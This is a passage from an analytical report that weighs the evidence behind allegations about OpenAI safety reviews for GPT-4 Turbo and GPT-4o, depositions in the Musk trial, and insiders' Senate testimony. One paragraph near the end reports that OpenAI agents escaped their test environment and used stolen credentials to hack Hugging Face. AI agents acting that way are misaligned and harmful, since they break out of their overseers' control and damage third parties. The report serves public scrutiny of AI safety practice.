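Murati described the episode in a video deposition shown to jurors on 6 May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) quotes the main exchanges. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and later became its chief strategy officer. She found "misalignment" between the two men, whose accounts were "not the same thing". She testified that she had the safety board review the model as a precaution.

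Murati also gave screenshots about the episode to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In a deposition for the same lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been discussing Altman with the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling them. He compiled a 52-page memo and sent it to the three of them as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

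The memo's opening page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and one section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". On 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three recipients signed the document dismissing Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

The public learned of all this much later. The Wall Street Journal published Keach Hagey's account of the firing in March 2025, The New Yorker published its investigation in April 2026, and Murati's deposition followed a month later. By then the story had passed through several people who knew very different things about it.

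| Person | Knew directly | Took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | What the lawyers had told him, and what he told Murati | Nothing that matters here |
| Kwon | What he had told Altman, if anything, and what he told Murati | What Altman told Murati |
| Murati | What Altman and Kwon each told her, and what she did about the review | What the lawyers had told Altman |
| Sutskever | What Murati told him and what her screenshots showed | What Altman and Kwon had said |
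| McCauley | What Murati and Sutskever told the directors | What Altman, Kwon and Murati had said to one another |

Whether a lawyer ever told Altman that the model needed no review is something only Altman and the lawyers can know directly.

### Sutskever under questioning

Near the end of Sutskever's deposition, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned him about the section on the safety board. He confirmed that all the screenshots in it had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about it. When Eddy asked whether he knew that the discussions with Altman had in fact disturbed Kwon, he said he had got this from Murati, "and I believed it". He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

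Eddy also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," Sutskever answered. At the time he had thought he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge". Asked whether relying on it had been a mistake, he said second-hand knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation", and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

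The memo helped bring down a chief executive, so its author's concession is remarkable, but it is not a retraction. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He no longer claimed to know that the section was accurate, though it may be.

As far as the testimony shows, nobody investigated further before the board acted. The memo suggested colleagues for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether they had done so and recalled no discussion of it. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not approached the people the memo named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." A message to Kwon, who worked at the same company, would have tested the section.

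Other claims in the memo had the same weakness. One was that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. That came from Murati too, and he did not ask Brockman about it. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from her, so its 52 pages are largely one person's evidence passed on by another. Sutskever was also ready to believe it, since he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

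The screenshots still have some value as evidence because they date from the time of the events, so neither Murati nor Sutskever could have coloured them with hindsight. But Murati chose which ones to pass on, and Sutskever wrote the headings.

### What Murati's testimony can carry

Murati is a far better witness than Sutskever on this episode because she spoke to both Altman and Kwon herself. She also risked prosecution for perjury if she knowingly invented either conversation. Her account is therefore strong evidence that the two men told her different things.

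It is weaker evidence that Altman lied. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she said, "No." But a person can say something untrue without knowing it, and "lied" is Peters's word for what she described. Altman may have made up the legal opinion, turned a hesitant remark by Kwon into a firm decision, or heard the opinion from a different lawyer. Eddy seemed to be probing that last possibility when she asked Sutskever if he was sure Kwon had still been general counsel at the time. Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title.

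The question was a fair one to put to a lawyer, since people could reasonably disagree about whether a cheaper version of a model the safety board had already reviewed was different enough to need another review.

Carelessness is a bit more plausible given a list of complaints about Altman's management that Murati wrote on 30 September 2022, more than a year before the firing, and apparently shared with him. According to Field, she complained that he would tell her that a person or team was failing while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to come to her directly when he was unsure. Someone with that habit could misreport a lawyer's advice without intending to deceive. However, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that Murati also testified that he was at times deceptive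 with her and others, and that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

The evidence about Murati's motives is mixed. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she could benefit from damage to Altman. But she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and hers was the first signature on the staff letter demanding his return. Toner, who lost her board seat because of his return, found Murati "remarkably passive" after the firing and said Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had contributed to it. If Murati had wanted to hurt Altman, she could have presented the episode as an attempt to get a dangerous model past its reviewers. Instead, she said her criticism was "completely management related", and in the published extracts she does not suggest that the model was unsafe.

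The one detail that flatters her is that she sent the model for review anyway. It is probably true, since the safety board's records or its Microsoft members could expose a false claim, and OpenAI would have had every reason to point to them, but it still rests on her word. A lawyer's question is not evidence, though Eddy's question to Sutskever about whether the review took place may mean that OpenAI's lawyers believed it had.

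Altman's replies have been too general to settle the matter. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that on 12 May he disagreed with the testimony that had depicted him as dishonest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that by then Musk's lawyers were using what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said to attack Altman's credibility. Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reported that Altman's lawyers responded with a brief calling the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". That description fits Sutskever's section on the safety board, which he could not vouch for, but it fits Murati's account poorly because she was testifying to her own conversations. None of these reports includes Altman's account of what Kwon told him, or a reply from Kwon, who could confirm or contradict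 Murati.

### What OpenAI published of the WilmerHale review

Lawyers had a chance to ask everyone involved about this two years before the trial. On 8 December 2023 OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. OpenAI (2023) announced that two directors from the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, were overseeing the review and had chosen the lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. The review ended in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including executives and members of the old board. Sutskever testified that they interviewed him.

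The summary attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. It says the board acted within its discretion but also concludes that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever's later testimony supported this, at least for his part of the process.

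Against Toner, the new directors cited the finding that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". That finding concerns only the old board's reasons for acting, so it does not refute either Toner's account or Murati's. It is also compatible with TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, which counted the Bing test in India among the red flags that led to the firing, because the directors could have objected more to not being told about the test than to its risk.

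The summary does not mention GPT-4 Turbo, Murati, Kwon or the Deployment Safety Board. WilmerHale evaluated the management issues that people had raised with the old board, so it very likely considered the memo, but OpenAI released only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. The committee that issued the summary had also recommended endorsing Altman's return and had little reason to include a particular false statement by him, so the omission does not show whether the lawyers found one. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust", which leaves open whether the directors were right to lose trust in Altman.

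Altman said he was pleased the investigation was over. According to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, he complained of "people with an agenda" who had leaked information to harm the company. He also apologised for how he had handled a dispute with a former director.

### How an attempted exemption became a skipped review

Murati's claim is about something Altman said, but several reports of the trial make it easy to think she claimed that OpenAI released a model its safety board had not seen.

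Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, wrote that Altman had incorrectly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model "to bypass an internal safety board", and then that they had supposedly let the company "leapfrog over certain safety protocols". Both phrases are defensible as descriptions of the permission Altman said he had. But the article leaves out that Murati had the model reviewed, so a reader will assume that OpenAI used that permission.

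McCauley's version, as reported, mixes up two events. Jurors watched parts of her video deposition on 7 May, the day after Murati's. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". But Microsoft ran the India test a year earlier, with an earlier version of GPT-4, and no other account describes GPT-4 Turbo launching first in India. McCauley may have confused the two events after several years. The reporter may also have confused them, because Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, had testified about the India test that day. The deposition would show whose error it was.

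Even an accurate account from McCauley would add little support, because what she knew about the legal department's supposed opinion came from Murati, whether directly or through Sutskever. McCauley testified that she had received Sutskever's pages of examples, and Toner's testimony shows that the directors had also talked to Murati. Three former insiders have now testified under oath about this episode, and a reader could easily mistake them for three independent witnesses to it.

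The outright error appears in an account of what a lawyer said. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofit governance, testified after McCauley. A lawyer asks an expert witness of this kind to assume certain facts and give an opinion on what would follow if the jury found them true, so the testimony does not establish what happened. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that one assumption Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave Schizer was that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

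Jurors had watched Murati say the opposite about the review only a day earlier. Molo may have overstated the evidence. Or he may have asked about each episode separately and the newspaper combined them, since Business Insider describes a question from the same examination about Microsoft testing a version of GPT-4 without review, which fairly describes the India case. Either way, Schizer's opinion applies only in part. If Murati is right, there was no unreviewed release, and the board could object only to a false statement to a colleague, which Schizer could still call unacceptable.

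Retellings also borrow from one another. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* took the model's name from the New Yorker and the testimony from The Verge, where Peters had referred only to one of OpenAI's GPT models. The article names the right model. Eddy, OpenAI's own lawyer, had called the episode "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever, six months before the New Yorker published, and she had no reason to attach the wrong model to it. But the article adds no evidence that the episode took place.

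### Verdict on GPT-4 Turbo

Nobody is known to have warned that GPT-4 Turbo would cause harm. Murati doubted that the model was exempt from review and insisted that the company follow its procedure and review it. Altman knew that the question of a review had come up, because he had raised the supposed exemption himself, but the reports do not say whether Murati told him about Kwon's answer.

There was no override either, since Murati got the review she wanted and there is no sign that Altman tried to stop it. If her account is accurate, OpenAI also followed its rule that the safety board reviews new models, so far as that rule covered GPT-4 Turbo. The Preparedness Framework did not exist until the following month. No one had predicted a harm, so there was no warning to check against what happened.

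Good evidence supports a narrower accusation, that what Altman told Murati about legal advice did not match Kwon's account. It is still unclear whether Altman knew that what he said was wrong. The episode is better evidence about his reliability as a manager than about any launch decision, and Murati offered it as a complaint about management.

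## GPT-4o, 2024: the one-week safety test

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the model needed a safety review at all. Everyone agrees that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, had a review, but OpenAI is accused of rushing it. The rush is well established, because someone on the team that ran the tests confirmed it. Lawyers suing OpenAI over a teenager's death have since used it to support a much larger claim, for which the evidence is weaker.

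### What the Washington Post reported

The Washington Post broke the story in July 2024, and Maine's Sun Journal reprinted it. Three anonymous people "familiar with the matter" told the Post that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet the May launch date that the company's leaders had set. The tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use it. The testers finished the tests in a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

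The word "we" suggests that this person worked at OpenAI, but the Post did not report whether any of the three had run the tests.

Its best source was a fourth person, a representative of the preparedness team, because he was describing his own work and had reason to make it sound better than he did. He also spoke anonymously, but he defended the tests. He confirmed that they had taken one week, which he thought was long enough to complete them. He denied that the team had "skirted" on them but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". He said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

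He also described preparations that complicate the critics' story. He had foreseen in April that time would be short, and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing and scheduled human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

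The fallback plan makes the party look less damning. OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o in May either way, so it could send out invitations without prejudging the test results. But the only evidence for the plan is the representative's statement, and the Post did not report what results would have counted as alarming.

He also said he had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the panel that reviews the testers' results, that it would have limited time to analyse them. This is worse for OpenAI than the party, because the panel had to wait for the results before starting its analysis, even though the testers could rehearse in advance.

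Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. Held's denial is consistent with the representative's admission and with most of what the three critics said, since none of them claimed in the article that OpenAI had skipped a test.

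Retellings often leave out why the staff were upset. According to the Post, they expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. Rosie Campbell had a similar view of the Bing test in India, that the model was fairly harmless but the precedent was bad. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* and the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) both relied on the Post's article for the testing story, and both omitted that staff expected the model to pass. Readers of only those versions could easily conclude that the testers thought the model was dangerous.

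### Nine days and a persuasion score

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the testers had nine days. This hardly contradicts the Post, because people may disagree about which days to count. The Journal also reported that a later analysis found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning its ability to change what people believe. That claim is more serious because it suggests that the rushed tests produced a wrong result.

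OpenAI had published its own account the month before. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, came out on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. It covers the four risks that the Preparedness Framework tracked at the time: cyberattacks, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-4o scored low on all of them except persuasion, where its text "marginally" crossed from low into medium.

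OpenAI tested how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. Overall the AI was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. In a voice experiment with more than 3,800 people, the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with a person.

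Under the release rule at the time, restated in the card, OpenAI would not release a model that scored high on any of these risks until safeguards had lowered the score to medium. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes the old rule in the same way. OpenAI could release a model with a medium score, so whether a higher persuasion score would have blocked GPT-4o depends on which threshold the Journal's sources meant.

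The later analysis is much more likely to have moved the model from low to medium than from medium to high. A move to medium would agree with the system card, so both accounts could be true, and the rule would have allowed the release. If the model moved to high, OpenAI should have withheld it, and the card published a false score that understated the risk. Safeguards that OpenAI added after the launch could not explain that gap, because the card gives the score before safeguards. OpenAI has not published the analysis, so a move to high remains possible.

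Even on the first reading, the order of events looks bad for OpenAI. If the analysis came after the launch, the company released GPT-4o before it had a reliable persuasion score, and the score later turned out to be within the permitted range. Measuring persuasion properly also takes time. In the voice experiment, researchers questioned people again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted, so the study must have taken longer than the week the Post described. OpenAI did not need this study for the May launch, because the new voice features came out later, but it suggests how little a tester can learn about persuasion in a few days.

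The single week was only part of the safety work, though. According to the card, more than 100 outside red teamers tried successive versions of the model from early March, about two months before the launch, to late June. The independent testing groups METR and Apollo Research examined the model only after OpenAI released the text version. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the model's ability to carry out long tasks on its own, and Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

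In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, saying it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor how people used its models after release. One outside researcher told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that this seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a launch. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". If staff now found a new model far more persuasive than GPT-4o, the framework would not require OpenAI to hold it back for that reason.

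### How the newspaper story became a lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations about self-harm with ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. Their *Complaint* (2025) quotes the conversations at length, as found on his devices. This part of the case therefore rests on documents from the time, and OpenAI could check any quotation against its own records.

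In their complaint, the Raines made their allegations about other people's conduct "upon information and belief", the usual phrase in American lawsuits for things that plaintiffs believe but did not witness. They also sued ten unidentified employees, accusing them among other things of overriding advice to delay the launch, and promised to name them once they learned who they were. The family's lawyers therefore probably had no witness to the decision when they filed, and much of what they alleged about it came from the Post.

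| Allegation about GPT-4o | Source | How it compares with the source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into one week | "Reports", evidently including the Post's | The Post reported the week but not the months |
| Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day | None given | The Post reported only that leaders had set a date in May |
| Altman "personally overruled" staff who wanted more time for red teaming | None given | The Post reported complaints from staff, but not that Altman answered them |
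| The preparedness team admitted that the timing was "squeezed" | The Post | Omits the same person's view that a week was enough |
| Employees were "dismayed" at the treatment of the new protocol | The Post | Omits that they expected the model to pass |
| William Saunders, a former engineer, saw "rushed" safety work | A podcast that the Post quoted | Omits that he had left in February, before these tests |
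| GPT-4o did much worse on self-harm in long conversations than in single questions | OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 | New evidence |
| OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT about suicide contradicted one another | OpenAI's Model Spec | New evidence, but nothing supports the claim that haste caused the contradiction |

The "dismayed" allegation is the clearest example of a claim becoming stronger between a news report and a court complaint. The Post's reporters, in their own words, described dismay among staff and referred to a "vaunted new preparedness protocol". The family's lawyers put quotation marks around "dismayed" and the phrase about the protocol, and attributed both to employees. They also dropped the start of the sentence, "Though they expected the technology to pass the tests". Lawyers write complaints to persuade, so balance isn't expected, but it would be a mistake to read this passage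 as employee testimony, because it is an edited sentence from a newspaper.

The allegation about Altman would be the most valuable if proven, because it would show that a warning reached the chief executive and he rejected it. The lawyers may have had a source they did not name, or they may have inferred it from the launch date not changing. Until they produce a document or a witness, the allegation adds no evidence to what the Post reported.

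Two days after the Raines sued, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their claim that Altman's deadline "made proper safety testing impossible". The newspaper correctly attributed the claim to the complaint, but the reporting was circular. Readers saw the claim as news from a court, although the evidence about testing had come from another newspaper a year earlier.

In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI, alleging that it made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the suits refer to whistleblowers and other internal critics and accuse OpenAI of hurrying from one model to the next with too little testing. The states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are best counted as one set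 of allegations. In the same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, helped to file four private suits. It had already filed about a dozen similar cases.

### The evidence that did not come from the Post

Other allegations are stronger because they rest on OpenAI's own documents. The most important is about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published scores for GPT-4o. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked a single harmful question, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges, which are more like the ones Adam had.

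This is good evidence that GPT-4o was less safe in long conversations than the simpler test suggested, but it fits poorly with the claim that a rushed week was to blame. If OpenAI was asking single questions, another month of them would have produced the same perfect score. The lawyers also overstated their point when they inferred that OpenAI had tested the model "almost entirely" this way. Red teaming is also a form of testing, though it does not replace a proper score. According to OpenAI, the outside red teamers began holding longer conversations in the second of their four phases, and self-harm was among the subjects they covered.

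The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week covered four categories of catastrophic risk, none of which concerned how a chatbot should treat a suicidal user. Even the persuasion tests asked people about politics. The Post's article could therefore be entirely accurate without explaining Adam's death. In its hurry, OpenAI may have skimped on its other safety work too, but the article is not evidence of that.

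The GPT-4o system card contains a passage that would have helped the Raines more, but their account of the launch omits it. During early testing, some users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but planned to study "emotional reliance" further. OpenAI had therefore noticed the risk of attachment by August 2024, a month before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly. The card does not date the remarks, so it is unclear whether they came before the launch. The complaint does quote OpenAI's apology for the flattering update it withdrew in April 2025, but this is poor evidence because the update came out two weeks after Adam died.

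On 22 October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint, and their side shifted its focus away from the rushed tests. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a one-page summary for journalists, described the claim that OpenAI had twice removed safeguards against suicide to increase engagement as "more damning". Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the family's lawyers said this changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. According to Futurism, the evidence was OpenAI's changes in May 2024 and February 2025 to its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave.

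This claim doesn't depend on anonymous sources, because anyone can compare dated versions of a public document. The comparison can prove that OpenAI changed its instructions, but the lawyers inferred the motive. Only the first change is close enough to the launch to be evidence about it, since the second came nine months later.

### Why Sutskever left

The Raines also alleged that the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, beginning with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI did announce his resignation the day after the launch. But the Post, which the lawyers relied on heavily elsewhere, had reported that he had been absent from the company since Altman's return in November 2023, six months earlier. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, so he had reasons to leave other than GPT-4o.

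Five weeks after the Raines sued, Sutskever testified under oath, and Elon Musk's lawyer asked him why he had left. He answered that he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. He had announced that company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024.

Only Sutskever has first-hand knowledge of his reasons, although he had some incentive to be polite. He testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that it had grown in value since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Despite these ties, he testified in the same deposition that he had wanted Altman dismissed. His mistrust of Altman may well have made a new company more attractive, but it began long before the GPT-4o tests. The allegation has more support in the case of Jan Leike, who resigned days later and publicly blamed the company's attitude to safety.

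### Where the litigation stands

OpenAI replied to the Raines in court in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. If this causation defence succeeded, OpenAI could win without showing that its testing had been adequate.

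MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 such lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge was in place. The Raines' case is one of them. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that lawyers at a July hearing expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

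The Raines' case appears to have no public trial date, and no court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI rushed the tests. The lawsuits could produce better evidence than anything published so far, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents before a trial. The most useful documents would be the results that went to the Safety Advisory Group, the later analysis of persuasion, and any message in which staff asked Altman for more time. If OpenAI settles first, the public may never see these documents.

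### Verdict on GPT-4o

Staff complained before the launch that they had too little time for safety testing. This was a fairly weak warning about the process, since they expected the model to pass and none of them is known to have named a harm.

Murati and other leaders knew about the time pressure because the preparedness team's representative discussed it with them in April. No public evidence shows that the employees' complaints reached Altman.

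OpenAI overrode the complaints in the sense that it kept its launch date, but it partly answered them by agreeing on a fallback plan. The allegation that Altman personally overruled the safety staff has no known source.

OpenAI does not appear to have broken its release rule, which allowed GPT-4o's medium score for persuasion and would have blocked a high one. The Raines allege that the short test violated established protocols, but the only Preparedness Framework requirement they cite concerns outside experts and auditors for high-risk systems, and GPT-4o did not score high on anything.

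The staff were right that a week was too short. The representative more or less admitted this, and the Journal's report that a later analysis changed the assessment of persuasion also supports it. There is no evidence that the haste let a catastrophic risk through. The harm alleged in the lawsuits is far more serious than anything the staff are known to have warned about, and OpenAI may turn out to be responsible for it. If so, the cause is more likely to be what OpenAI chose to test and how it instructed the model than the short testing period in May.

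## Employees who spoke under their own names

The four people who described the GPT-4o tests to The Washington Post were anonymous, but other insiders have criticised their companies under their own names, in an open letter, before the US Senate and in court. Readers can check what a named person was in a position to know. However, few of these named critics have described a particular launch decision, and those who did mostly relied on what others had reported.

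### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., June 2024) asked AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Five of the seven had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The six anonymous signatories all came from OpenAI and included the only four signatories still working at that company.

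The signatories made four requests of companies. Companies should not use contracts to stop criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with benefits they had already earned. They should let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should tolerate open criticism that does not reveal trade secrets. They should not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate internal channel, if one existed.

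The letter did not mention any model or release. The allegation about GPT-4 in India came from Kokotajlo's newspaper interview, and the other twelve signatories had not endorsed it. The letter is good evidence that some staff felt unable to speak, but not of what they would have said.

OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline dates from April 2024, two months before the letter, according to OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations, and a committee of the board may hear of certain issues. This arrangement meets only part of the second request, because the first people to read a report work for the management it may criticise. An employee who thinks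 a launch is hasty, but legal and within policy, has no obvious reason to use the hotline.

### What the witnesses told the Senate

On 17 September 2024, four former insiders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Helen Toner had been an OpenAI director, and William Saunders had spent three years there as a researcher. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google, and David Evan Harris at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, put them under oath and added their written statements to the record.

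The table sorts the main claims from two of those statements, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) and *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), and from the posts Jan Leike published when he left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, means AI roughly as capable as a human.

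| Who | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders | For long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen GPT-4 | Witnessed |
| Saunders | OpenAI "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" | His judgement, with no example |
| Saunders | Superalignment's leaders and many researchers resigned after struggling to get resources | Partly witnessed: he was on the team, but left before its leaders did |
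| Saunders | OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | Told: he had resigned seven months before the model came out |
| Saunders | AGI could arrive in as little as three years, and OpenAI may miss dangerous abilities in future models | Forecast |
| Toner | Her time on the board showed her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line" | Witnessed, but with no incident |
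| Toner | In some companies, launch dates dictate how much safety work gets done | Told, mostly: she said she had heard such examples from across the industry |
| Toner | Some scientists and engineers at AI companies expect AGI within one to three years | Told |
| Leike | He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for some time" | Witnessed |
| Leike | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | His judgement |
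| Leike | OpenAI was not on course to solve the safety problems of its next models | Forecast |

Saunders's claim about theft is the most useful one in the table, because he was describing his own access and OpenAI could have contradicted him from its records. It also has some support. The New York Times had reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former researcher, has described warning the board about weak security. But the claim is about guarding a model, not about whether OpenAI should have released one.

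His complaint about "deployment over rigor" is more relevant to launch decisions. Asked about incentives, he said OpenAI would tell customers that it would ship by a certain date, and only then decide how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics". This closely resembles the Post's account of GPT-4o, but he had left before those tests. He may have been describing earlier launches. If so, his account is independent evidence of this pattern, though he did not name a launch that anyone could check.

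One of Saunders's forecasts, that AI systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own, has held up well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had got out of their test environment and used stolen credentials to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). His fear that OpenAI would fail to notice a dangerous ability has held up less well, at least for the Astra model, which OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks before releasing it.

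Toner wrote that she did not know how long the world had to prepare for smarter-than-human AI, or how hard it would be to control. She was similarly careful when Senator Blumenthal asked what she had in mind when she wrote about fragile guardrails. She gave two examples. Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to "tens of thousands of users in India" without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, which she later called a breach by Microsoft. OpenAI had also released GPT-4o the day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage it, amid concerns inside the company that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments.

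She introduced both as matters of public reporting. She had little choice with GPT-4o, since she had left the board six months before the launch. She did not say that Altman had moved the date to beat Google, which the Raine family's lawyers later alleged. She was a director at the time of the India case and may have known more, but she told the senators that she was bound by confidentiality. Citing the press let her raise the subject safely, but it also means that her testimony under oath adds little to what newspapers had already printed.

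Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, gave Toner an easy chance to attack Altman. He read out Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tests extensively and consults outside experts before any release, and asked if it was accurate. Toner said it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", and that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She also described safety teams that receive a product a couple of weeks before a deadline, but added that she did not mean any specific incident at OpenAI. She would probably have been less careful if she had wanted revenge.

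Leike's posts did not name GPT-4o or any other model, though they are easy to read as a protest against GPT-4o because they appeared on 17 May, four days after its release. He wrote that the disagreement was an old one, and he listed subjects he thought deserved more effort, including security, monitoring and preparedness. The easiest of his claims to check was that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so its records would show whether it kept the promise. Saunders backed Leike under oath on the shortage of resources. Leike had been his manager, so they had probably discussed it, but both had experienced it directly.

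### What kept other people quiet

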